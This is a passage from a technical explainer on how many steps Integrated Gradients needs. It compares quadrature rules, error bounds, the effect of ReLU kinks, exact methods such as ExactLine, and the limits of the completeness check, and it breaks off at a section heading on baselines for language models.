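How many steps a smooth network needs depends on how quickly its gradient changes. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient along the line, the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. A linear model has L = 0, and a score that bends sharply has a large L. Niwarthana and colleagues state a bound for each link of their path through observed genotypes. For a single straight line, it is

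|computed total − exact total| ≤ L‖x − x′‖² / (2m)

The proof looks at one interval of length 1/m at a time:

1. The rule uses the gradient at the right end of the interval for the whole interval. At a position s before that end, the true input is a distance s‖x − x′‖ away, so the gradient there differs by at most Ls‖x − x′‖.
2. The rate at which the score changes along the line is the gradient multiplied by the direction of travel, x − x′. It is therefore off by at most Ls‖x − x′‖².
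3. Integrating over s from 0 to 1/m gives an error of at most L‖x − x′‖²/(2m²) for the interval.
4. There are m intervals, so the total error is at most L‖x − x′‖²/(2m).

For the attribution of a single feature, |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| replaces one of the two factors of ‖x − x′‖.

The bound halves when the number of steps doubles and quadruples when the baseline is twice as far away. For the wire, L is √10 along the line and the squared distance is 2, so the bound is about 3.16/m. At ten steps the bound is 0.316, and the actual error is 0.155.

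For a real network, nobody knows L, as Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge, so the bound is more useful for its form than for choosing m. It can also be much larger than the true error. If a softplus of sharpness k replaces the ReLU in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), L is k/4 and the bound between 0 and 2 is k/(2m). With k = 100, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only after more than 500 steps, although the true error falls below 0.1 after a few dozen at most.

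### Faster rules for smooth gradients

Write g(α) for the quantity under the integral, feature i's slope times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If g has enough derivatives, the rules have these bounds:

| Rule | Largest possible error | Effect of doubling m |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right endpoint | max \|g′\| / (2m) | Halves the bound |
| Midpoint | max \|g″\| / (24m²) | Quarters the bound |
| Trapezoidal | max \|g″\| / (12m²) | Quarters the bound |
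| Gauss–Legendre | max \|g⁽²ᵐ⁾\| × (m!)⁴ / ((2m + 1) × ((2m)!)³) | Usually shrinks it by a huge factor |

The last row, which *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) gives for an interval of any length, involves the derivative of order 2m. The factorials in the denominator soon outgrow the other factors unless the high derivatives also grow very quickly. In an example from *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), integrating sin(3x) from 0 to π with a relative error of about one in 100,000 takes about 900 evaluations with the trapezoidal rule and seven with Gauss–Legendre.

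Experiments on smooth functions match these rates. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same path integral to a function of 10,000 agents whose exact attributions are known. With the midpoint rule, the relative error was 0.004 at 5 points, 0.001 at 10 and 0.00025 at 20, so each doubling divided the error by four. In a test on 100 synthetic features, Michiels and colleagues found that the completeness gap of their causal variant roughly halved with each doubling. Their calculation combines a Riemann sum with an approximate derivative. Both have errors of order 1/m, and the test does not separate them.

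Random points, as in Expected Gradients, do worse than even the endpoint rules, with a typical error of order 1/√m. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, avoid random sampling in a case that seems to call for it. They average Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn at random from the line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this average equals a single integral along the line, in which the gradient at α has a weight equal to the probability that the random baseline lies before α. An ordinary Riemann sum can then compute it with an error of order 1/m, at the cost of one explanation. (The weighting changes what the method measures, so the attributions no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′).)

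Random points are attractive when even a few gradients per explanation are too many. In *IGU-LoRA*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) use Integrated Gradients to score how much each of a language model's weights matters to the training loss during fine-tuning. The trapezoidal rule with N intervals would need N + 1 gradients each time, so they draw one random interior point for each batch of training data and average over batches. Their stated error bound adds a sampling term of order 1/√M, for M batches, to the usual trapezoidal term.

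That bound cannot hold for the printed formula, which keeps the trapezoidal factor of 1/(2N) but includes only one of the N − 1 interior gradients. If the gradient is the same everywhere, the result is 2/N of the correct value, or a tenth for N = 20, however many batches are averaged. The scores therefore do not estimate the integral, though they may still rank the weights usefully.

### What a kink does to every rule

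All the fast rates assume a smooth gradient, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has one such jump. Between 0 and 2, the quantity under the integral is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, and the exact attribution is 1. If the software takes the slope at the kink as 0, the rules give:

| m | Left | Right | Midpoint | Trapezoidal | Gauss–Legendre |
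|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 |

The right-endpoint rule gets worse when m goes from 3 to 4, because the second of the four points lands on the kink and contributes nothing. Its error is 1/m for odd m and 2/m for even m. Each of the other rules is exact for every second value of m and wrong for the rest. Gauss–Legendre, the best rule for the wire, is the worst or joint worst at m = 3 and m = 5. Captum's default of 50 points happens to give exactly 1, because the kink is in the middle and half the weight lies on each side, but 51 points would give 0.97.

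If kinks are allowed, no fixed rule can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/m. Any m points leave a gap of at least 1/(m + 1), either between two neighbours or at an end. Suppose the integrand jumps by J inside that gap. Moving the jump from one side of the gap to the other changes the exact integral by at least J/(m + 1), but the computed sum stays the same because none of the evaluated gradients change. The error must therefore be at least J/(2(m + 1)) for at least one position of the jump.

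A single large jump in the gradient is a worst case. A large network has thousands of small jumps whose errors partly cancel, so rules that rely on smoothness can still help. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) found that the trapezoidal rule usually needed fewer steps than the endpoint rules on small image classifiers. But on every network tested, it was less accurate than both endpoint rules for some images. Captum describes Gauss–Legendre as the rule that converges fastest, which is true for smooth networks but not guaranteed for ReLU networks.

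The table also shows why an accurate result at one step count proves little. Sotoudeh and Thakur found in practice that five steps could be very accurate for an image while four or six were very inaccurate. They called these cases lucky guesses, and counted a rule as accurate only if its error stayed within their tolerance when up to five more steps were added.

Doubling the number of steps to see whether the answer changes is a common check in numerical work, but a kink can make this check fail too. If the input to f is 10/3 instead of 2, the kink lies at α = 0.3. The exact answer is still 1, but the right-endpoint rule gives 0.83 with 4, 8 and 16 steps because none of the added points falls between 0.25 and 0.3. Comparing the sum for m steps with the sums for a few neighbouring values of m, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did, is safer than comparing it only with the sum for 2m.

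### ExactLine: splitting the line at the kinks

Kinks cause errors only because the rule chooses its evaluation points without using the kinks' locations. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds those locations. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of its logit is constant between kinks, and one gradient evaluation is enough for each stretch.

The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that a ReLU receives the value q at the start of a stretch and r at the end. Its input changes linearly in between, so it reaches zero at

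α = −q / (r − q)

If this number lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm cuts the stretch there. On each piece, the inputs to the next layer are again linear, so the same formula finds the next set of cuts. Max pooling adds a cut wherever a different value becomes the largest. When the algorithm reaches the output, it computes one gradient in the middle of each piece, multiplies each feature's slope by how far the feature moves across the piece, and adds up the results.

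As x goes from 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU in f, 1 − x, falls from 1 to −1 and crosses zero at α = ½. The slope of f is 1 before the crossing and 0 after it, and x moves by 1 on each side, so the attribution is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Two gradients, one from each side of the crossing, are enough to compute this exactly, whereas 51 Gauss–Legendre points leave an error.

Computing exact attributions is far too slow for routine use on large networks because there are so many pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the exact attributions took an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients per image. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as dˡ for l ReLU layers of d units each. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running the algorithm on a test set to find out how many steps the usual approximation needs for a given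 network. They used it this way to measure the approximation's error, which was large.

ExactLine also needs a score that is piecewise linear. A logit can qualify, but a probability cannot, because softmax is curved. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, object that modern networks contain other curved operations, such as attention and layer normalisation. This rules out transformers, but not the standard versions of ResNet and InceptionV3, which they also include. Both use batch normalisation, which ExactLine can handle because it is a fixed linear operation after training. The obstacle for those networks is the number of linear pieces.

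### Polynomial networks: a known number of points

Another way to get an exact integral is to build a network that suits the quadrature rule. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, do this for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes. Their framework, APEX, replaces each ReLU with

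z + θz²

where θ is a number learned in training. It also replaces the usual normalisation with multiplication by learned constants. Everything else in the network is linear, so the logit is a polynomial in the input features, and its degree follows from the number of blocks B:

1. The input has degree 1. Each block squares its values once, which at most doubles the degree, so after B blocks the degree is at most 2ᴮ.
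2. Taking a slope lowers the degree by one, to at most 2ᴮ − 1. Substituting the straight line turns each slope into a polynomial in α of no higher degree.
3. Gauss–Legendre with m points is exact up to degree 2m − 1, so m = 2ᴮ⁻¹ points are enough.

With the four blocks used in the experiments, the slopes are polynomials of degree at most 15, so eight points are enough to compute the integral exactly for any baseline. The completeness gap fell to the level of rounding error at eight points.

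The polynomial network was less accurate than the standard one on four of the five datasets, by under a percentage point, and slightly more accurate on the fifth. On some datasets it needed much longer training, up to 800 passes through the data instead of 100. Depth is a more serious limit, because each extra block doubles the number of points. Ten blocks would need 512 points, and the repeated squaring can make the values inside the network grow very large.

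The guarantee covers only logits, and Feng and colleagues warn that it does not extend to networks with ReLUs, attention or batch normalisation, although batch normalisation with fixed statistics is linear and so would not raise the degree. It is also unclear how much users gain from exactness, because ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points scored almost the same as the exact method on tests of faithfulness when the researchers ran it on the same polynomial networks. The main benefits are that the exact method needs eight gradients instead of 50 and that users do not have to guess whether 50 points are enough.

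### Networks that need one gradient

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reduce the cost to a single gradient by removing the constant, or bias, from every neuron. If the network otherwise contains only linear layers, ReLUs and average or max pooling, its logit is then homogeneous: multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the logit by α,

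F(αx) = αF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α × (slope at αx) = α × (slope at x), so the slope is the same at every point between zero and the input. The average in the formula for Integrated Gradients is then just the slope at the input, and with a zero baseline

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × input, which for these networks is complete and satisfies the other axioms of the 2017 paper. Hesse and colleagues prove a more general result for functions with F(αx) = αᵏF(x), where k is at least 1. The slope at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the slope at x, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ as α goes from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so the attribution is (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ. For the wire, k = 3 and the slopes at (1, 1) are 1 and 2, so the attributions are ⅓ and ⅔.

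Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a version of ResNet-50. The user has to train the network without biases from the start, so the shortcut doesn't help with an existing model.

The saving matters most when a developer uses attributions during training, for example to penalise a network for relying on features it should ignore. Every training step then needs new attributions. In one such task, Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the results of the single gradient. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as with the single gradient.

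The restriction to a zero baseline is harder to accept, because zero can represent absence poorly and the user cannot change it without losing the shortcut. A network without biases also always has a logit of 0 for a zero input, which may not suit the task. Along the line from the baseline to the input, its logit is exactly proportional to α, unlike that of an ordinary network, so it does not show the saturation that Integrated Gradients was designed to handle.

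### Placing the steps unevenly

Most users have an ordinary network that they cannot rebuild, with too many kinks to find. They can still place more steps where the gradient changes quickly. As Niwarthana and colleagues point out, this affects only the discretisation error because the path stays the same, provided that each gradient is weighted by the length of the line segment it represents.

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, starts from an approximate error bound for the left-endpoint rule with points at any spacing:

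|error| ≲ ½ Σₖ |g′(αₖ)| × (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

A wide interval is harmless where g hardly changes and costly where it changes quickly. The algorithm chooses the points as follows:

1. Take a small sample of images, 200 in the experiments, and compute the gradients at 128 evenly spaced points on each image's line.
2. For each pixel, estimate |g′| between neighbouring points by dividing the change in g by the distance between them.
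3. Average these estimates over all pixels and images, which leaves a single curve that shows how fast the gradients change at each α.
4. Search for the set of m points that makes the error bound smallest for this curve. Swain and Singhi use Powell's method, a standard search that needs no derivatives.
5. Use the same points for every image from then on.

By calculus, the best density of points when m is large, and the one the search should find, is proportional to the square root of |g′|. For example, suppose |g′| is 81 on the first tenth of the line and 1 on the rest. The points should then be nine times as dense on the first tenth, which puts half of them there. This lowers the bound from 9/(2m) with even spacing to 3.24/(2m). The error is still of order 1/m, but the user needs only about a third as many steps for the same guarantee.

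For InceptionV3 on ImageNet with a black baseline, the curve peaks at about α = 0.1, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise, so RiemannOpt places its points more densely there. The preparation requires about 25,600 gradients, but only once for each network. The curves for individual images looked much alike, which supports using one set of points for all of them. Swain and Singhi suggest that the peak's position depends more on training, such as the random brightness changes applied to InceptionV3's training images, than on the individual image.

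The method reduced the completeness gap for Integrated Gradients, mostly when there were few steps. It helped Guided Integrated Gradients less, probably because that method's path changes with the position of the steps, while the error bound assumes a fixed path. If an image's gradients change in an unusual place, the method doesn't add steps there.

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, adapt the steps to each image instead. They cut the line into a few equal intervals, run the network at the boundaries, and divide the steps among the intervals in proportion to the square root of the change in the predicted probability. If the probability changes by 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 over four intervals, 80 steps are split into 40, 20, 10 and 10. A split in direct proportion would leave the last two intervals with about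 four steps each, and Bhat and Raychowdhury found that such a split gave too few steps to intervals where the probability changes little. Using more than eight intervals caused the same problem. The preparation takes one run of the network per boundary, and the method reached the same completeness gap with roughly a third of the steps.

However, the change in the score is a poor guide to how fast individual gradients change. Bhat and Raychowdhury's rule assigns few steps to saturated stretches, even though these contributed a large share of the attributions in tests by Miglani and colleagues. RiemannOpt measures the gradients pixel by pixel before averaging, so it can detect changes in these stretches that cancel out in the score.

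## How large the numerical error is, and what the completeness check misses

The usual advice on step counts comes from the 2017 paper, in which Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps are generally enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommended checking that the attributions roughly add up to F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if they do not. For their translation system they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear.

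The 5% in this advice refers to the error in the integral, which users cannot observe because they don't know the exact value. The check uses the completeness gap, a different quantity that takes only two extra runs of the network to compute. Later papers often treat 5% as a limit on the gap, as Swain and Singhi do.

By default, Captum uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points and a zero baseline. It makes even the simple check easy to skip, because it returns the gap, called the convergence delta, only if the user asks for it. The delta is in units of the score, so the user has to divide it by F(x) − F(x′) to apply a 5% limit. A delta of 0.02 is 0.2% of the change when a logit rises by 10, but two thirds of the change when a probability rises by 0.03. The documentation describes the delta only as a possible "proxy of correctness".

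By default, Captum processes every step for every example in a single batch, so 32 images with 50 steps become 1,600 inputs. A user who runs out of memory can set a smaller internal batch size without reducing the number of steps.

### Measurements from 2019 and 2024

Measuring the error in individual attributions requires their exact values. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to compute exact attributions for three small networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, with a black baseline. They then approximated these attributions with the left-endpoint rule, using enough steps for the total to match the change in score. The average relative errors were 25%, 24% and 45%, although the approximations had passed the completeness check.

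Luck may explain part of this, because anyone who raises m until the total matches will tend to stop at an accidental match. When the researchers instead required a lasting error below 5% against the exact values, the networks needed these step counts on average:

| Network | Left endpoint | Right endpoint | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 |

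The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they understate the number of steps needed. They are within the 2017 range but well above Captum's default of 50. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test Gauss–Legendre.

Swain and Singhi's measurements from 2024 cover a larger network, InceptionV3, and about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They had no exact values, so they report the completeness gap as a share of the change in score:

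| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| The same with RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| The same with RiemannOpt | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 78.6% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| The same with RiemannOpt | 66.6% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 61.0% |

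Only one of these 24 averages is below 5%. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the gap falls by about half or more each time the number of steps doubles, so about 170 steps should reduce it to 5%. In tests by Miglani and colleagues, the logit of a similar network made most of its rise, on average, in a stretch of the path that holds only about five of 16 evenly spaced points, so the large gap at 16 steps is unsurprising. On the blurred path, 16 steps placed by RiemannOpt give the same gap as 64 evenly spaced steps.

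The completeness gap for Guided Integrated Gradients barely shrinks as the number of steps, m, increases. The path depends on m, so increasing m also changes the integral that the sum approximates. The method also favors pixels with small slopes, which probably widens the gap because the computed contribution is too small if those slopes grow during a move.

### Convergence studies from 2026

Some newer measurements are much more encouraging. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models and test its attributions on a graph network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead. The network has about 4.8 million inputs, and the baseline sets every field to its long-term average. With just four steps, the median gap was 4% for the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, though the gap exceeded 5% for some of them.

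The researchers also examined two forecasts made as Hurricane Laura came ashore in 2020. Four steps left a gap of 0.6% for temperature and 1.2% for rainfall, and 64 steps reduced it to about 0.01%. Only one pair of the most important input fields swapped ranks between 4 and 64 steps. The tool therefore uses four steps by default to save time, and the researchers suggest eight for users with a graphics processor.

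Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide a network's output among the routes that signals take through its hidden units. The contributions of all the routes that start at one pixel add up to that pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution, so the completeness gap means the same thing as it does for Integrated Gradients. On a small ReLU network for handwritten digits, the gap was below 1% with eight steps.

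The other network was ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, with the average ImageNet image as the baseline. For the class "pill bottle", the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For three other classes, the gap at 512 steps ranged from 0.05% to 1.1%.

The smallest gaps come from a network of 17,308 genes and proteins, which Passigan and Kellis (2026) trained in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* to identify which gene an experimenter had switched off in a cell. With 32 or 64 Gauss–Legendre points, the gaps in four calculations were between 0.00000003 and 0.00001 logits.

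Gaps can also vary widely within a single study. Michiels and colleagues computed 25,450 explanations of models with 6,941 gene features. The median gap for Integrated Gradients was 0.0033 in units of the score, and the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. That ratio exaggerates the variation, because in a large sample the errors in a few explanations will cancel almost perfectly by chance. Their causal variant had a median gap of 0.0675, which they attribute to its approximate derivative.

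### Why the gaps differ so much

Niwarthana and colleagues state an error bound of L‖x − x′‖²/(2m) for the right-endpoint rule. The bound accounts for much of the spread because it depends on how quickly the gradient changes (L) and how far the baseline is from the input (‖x − x′‖), as well as on the number of steps (m).

The gene network uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which suits Gauss–Legendre quadrature. The weather network has a connection that copies the latest value of the forecast variable directly into the forecast. That part of the model is linear, so a single step integrates it exactly. InceptionV3 has neither advantage. Swain and Singhi's tests also started from a black image, which is usually much farther from a photograph than an average image is, and used the left-endpoint rule, which converges slowly.

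The studies also summarise their gaps differently. Swain and Singhi average the relative gaps of individual images. The ViT-B/16 figures are for attributions that Liu and colleagues averaged over the 50 images of a class, so positive and negative gaps can cancel out. The gaps for single images may well be larger.

None of these studies varies the network, the baseline and the rule separately, so we can't tell from them which matters most. But a step count that works for one model may not suit another: four steps left a smaller gap for the weather network than 128 did for InceptionV3.

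### How errors cancel in the total

Let eᵢ be the error in feature i's attribution, the computed value minus the exact one. The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the completeness gap is the sum of the errors:

gap = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Positive and negative errors can cancel in this sum. As Swain and Singhi point out, the size of the gap is therefore only a lower bound on the total error |e₁| + … + |eₙ|.

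The completeness check misses errors that cancel, even when they are large. An extreme case is the function F = x₁³ − x₂³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, the slopes are 3α² and −3α², so the exact attributions are 1 and −1. With two steps, the right-endpoint rule evaluates the slopes at α = ½ and α = 1. The slopes for x₁ are 0.75 and 3, which average 1.875, and the average for x₂ is −1.875. The computed attributions are almost twice their correct size, but they still add up to 0, the exact change in score.

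| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.875 | −1.875 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.406 | −1.406 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.195 | −1.195 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.030 | −1.030 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The same problem can occur when the score changes. Adding a third feature to make F = x₁³ − x₂³ + x₃ raises the total to 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). The new feature's attribution is exactly 1 at any step count, so the gap is still 0%.

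Nor does it require negative attributions. Take

F = x₁³ + 1 − (1 − x₂)³

with the same baseline and input as the first function. The effect of x₁ comes late on the line and the effect of x₂ comes early, and each feature should get 1. Four right-endpoint steps give 1.406 and 0.656. The total is 2.06 instead of 2, a gap of 3%, so the result passes a 5% check although one attribution is 41% too high and the other 34% too low.

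A standard approximation from numerical analysis shows when to expect this. If gᵢ(α) is the quantity under feature i's integral and is smooth, the right-endpoint rule has an error of about

eᵢ ≈ (gᵢ(1) − gᵢ(0)) / (2m)

Adding this up over the features gives a gap of about (g(1) − g(0))/(2m), where g is the rate at which the score changes along the line. The gap is therefore small whenever the score changes equally fast at both ends of the line.

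One such case is a score that is flat near the baseline and flat again near the input because of saturation. The slopes for individual pixels need not be small there, as Kapishnikov and colleagues' example photograph showed. When they are not small, the contributions of different pixels cancel in the score, and most of their errors cancel in the gap.

Feng and colleagues prove a theorem in 2026 that seems to contradict this. For an m-step Riemann sum, it states that the completeness gap equals the absolute quadrature error of the path integral, and the paper uses it to justify the gap as a stand-in for numerical error. The proof adds up the features before it approximates anything:

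1. The computed attributions add up to the average of dF/dα at the m steps.
2. That average is a right-endpoint sum for a single integral, the integral of dF/dα from 0 to 1.
3. The exact value of this integral is F(x) − F(x′), so the error of the sum is the gap.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only this combined integral. In the example with two cubes, the combined quantity is 3α² − 3α² = 0 everywhere, so every rule integrates it exactly. The eight-point guarantee for Feng and colleagues' polynomial networks does not rely on this theorem. It is stronger because the networks' degree limit applies to each feature's slope separately, which makes each attribution exact.

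In Liu and colleagues' digit network, the gap was small even though some contributions were missing. They studied one hidden neuron on 1,012 images of the digit 3. With eight steps, the network's overall gap was already below 1%, but on 179 images the computed contribution of every route through that neuron was exactly 0, while finer sums gave non-zero values. With 16 steps, this still happened on 38 images. Presumably the neuron was active only between the sampled points. They had chosen this neuron because its net contribution was small, and they found that large positive and negative contributions through it nearly cancelled, so omitting all of them changes the total very little.

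A large gap proves that something is wrong, but it can make the error look more serious than it is. For the heated wire, ten right-endpoint steps give a total of 1.155 instead of 1. Both attributions are too large by the same factor, so the split of ⅓ to the resistance and ⅔ to the current is still right. A gap can also look large because it is measured against a small change in score. If the exact attributions are 10 and −9 and the computed ones are 10.5 and −9, the gap is 50% of the change in score but under 3% of the attributions' combined absolute size.

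### Checking the attributions themselves

A better test computes the attributions with m steps and again with 2m, then compares them feature by feature:

change = Σᵢ |Aᵢ(2m) − Aᵢ(m)| / Σᵢ |Aᵢ(2m)|

Here Aᵢ(m) is feature i's attribution with m steps. Taking absolute values before adding prevents the errors from cancelling. For the two cubes, the change from two steps to four is 33%, so the test detects the error that the completeness check misses. The change from 50 steps to 100 is 1.5%.

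The change in the attributions when m doubles also gives an estimate of the remaining error. If doubling m halves the error, the error left at 2m is about as large as the change. In the example, the attributions at 100 steps are indeed 1.5% too large. If doubling m divides the error by four, as with the trapezoidal rule on a smooth function, the remaining error is about a third of the change.

Passigan and Kellis use a strict version of this test. They compute every set of attributions with 16 and then 32 Gauss–Legendre points, and accept the result if the absolute changes add up to no more than about 0.1% of the sum of the absolute attributions. Otherwise they try 64 points and then 128, and if the results still have not settled, the calculation stops without an answer. Three of the four calculations mentioned above passed at 32 points and one at 64. They also check the total, but compare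 its gap with the sum of the absolute attributions rather than with the change in score, which could be close to zero.

The extra computation is modest. Comparing the sums at 16 and 32 points takes 48 gradients, slightly fewer than one run with Captum's default of 50 steps. With an endpoint rule, the sum with 2m steps reuses the m gradients already computed, so the comparison takes only 2m gradients in total.

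Which comparison to make depends on how people will use the attributions. Lucatelli and colleagues report the correlation between the attribution maps for m and 2m steps, and how closely the two rankings of input fields agree. Correlation ignores a common scale factor, so for the two cubes, the attributions from two steps and from four are perfectly correlated although all of them are far too large. This error in scale is acceptable for a heat map, where only the pattern matters, but not for an insurer who wants to know how much each item added to a premium.

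Liu and colleagues used the values at 512 steps as a reference. Because they care about the strongest routes, they measured how many of the reference's top 10, 100 and 1,000 routes also appeared in the corresponding list at smaller step counts. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 90% for the vast majority of images, and the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

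Kinks can still make these tests pass by accident, so it is reasonable to run the comparison on a few dozen typical inputs, including a few neighbouring step counts, and to choose an m at which the results for nearly all of them have settled. The remaining inputs can have more steps. For example, *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model, uses 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

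### Methods with a correct total by construction

Some methods have no completeness gap at any step count. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the observation that only part of each move along the path changes the score. The part in the direction of the gradient does, while the part perpendicular to it does not, and they regard attributions from the perpendicular part as noise. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, works as follows at each step:

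1. Compute the gradient g at the current point.
2. Run the network at the current point and the next one, and record the change in score, d.
3. Add gᵢ² × d / (g₁² + … + gₙ²) to the attribution of feature i.

The fractions gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²) add up to 1, so the attributions from each step add up to exactly d, the change in score over that step. These changes add up to F(x) − F(x′) over the whole path, whether there are two steps or 200. The total is therefore correct even if the sampled gradients represent the path poorly.

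A small function shows how this hides numerical error. For F = x₁ + x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the left-endpoint rule and IDGI use the same gradients:

| Steps | Integrated Gradients | Gap | IDGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 50% | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 25% | 1.375 and 0.625 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 0.75 | 12.5% | 1.155 and 0.845 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.956 and 1.044 | 0 |

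With one step, IDGI attributes nothing to x₂, although x₂ should receive slightly more than half of the total. The completeness gap is 0 in every row, so it doesn't reveal this error. Comparing each feature's attribution at m and 2m steps still does, because the attributions keep changing until m is large enough.

The last row also shows that IDGI does not converge to Integrated Gradients. The two methods differ even for linear models, where Integrated Gradients has no numerical error. For F = x₁ + 3x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. IDGI gives them 0.3 and 2.7, crediting x₁ although its value never changes. For F = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the score is constant along the line, so IDGI gives both features 0, while Integrated Gradients gives them 1 and −1. IDGI also loses linearity, as its authors acknowledge. Because it squares the slopes,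 its attributions depend on the units of the features.

IDGI still improved the scores of three path methods on several measures of explanation quality in tests on 11 ImageNet classifiers. The IDGI paper states that the method is not intended to remove numerical error, so a zero gap should not count as evidence that it does.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, applies a similar idea to the layers of a language model to find where the model's prediction of the next word settles. At each chosen layer, the method passes the hidden state, the list of numbers computed so far, directly to the final stage, which turns it into probabilities. It then credits the layer with the change in the word's probability since the previous chosen layer.

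The exact value of that credit is the integral of the gradient along the line between the two hidden states, which equals the difference in probability between its two ends. IG-Lens computes this difference directly, so it needs no gradients, and the number of steps doesn't affect the result. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the totals were the same at 4 and 64 steps, apart from rounding. An ordinary Riemann sum with m steps had a gap of order 1/m.

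Unlike in IDGI, each layer's credit in IG-Lens is a single number that doesn't need to be divided further, so the individual credits are exact as well as the total. But the total would be correct for any sequence of hidden states, even a meaningless one, because the intermediate probabilities always cancel. It is also correct for any choice of layers, although the individual credits change. In one example, for the word "is", layer 13 gets a credit of 0.753 and layer 14 gets 0.188. If the user leaves out layer 13, layer 14 gets 0.941.

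Nguyen accepts that completeness cannot show whether the layer the method picks out matters to the model. Nguyen proposes disabling that layer and checking whether the word's probability falls more than when another layer is disabled.

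## Baselines and step counts in language models

Integrated Gradients requires inputs that can change gradually, but a language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training (768 numbers in BERT-base, a small and widely used text model). These numbers can change gradually, so users treat the embeddings as the input and move them in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values.

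*XU-RS* notes that the points on that line need not correspond to any word. As with the genetic variants, the model has only received embeddings from its own table, so almost the whole path is out of distribution.

### One number per token

A prompt of 100 tokens gives BERT-base 76,800 input numbers and as many attributions, but users want one per token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) adds up each token's attributions, which preserves completeness and the signs. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a token's attributions as a vector and takes its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. *XU-RS* does the same for its rankings.

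The sum and the length can differ. If a token has two numbers with attributions of 3 and −3, the sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2. The length also cannot show that a token lowered the score, and the lengths do not add up to F(x) − F(x′).

### Zero, padding and other baselines

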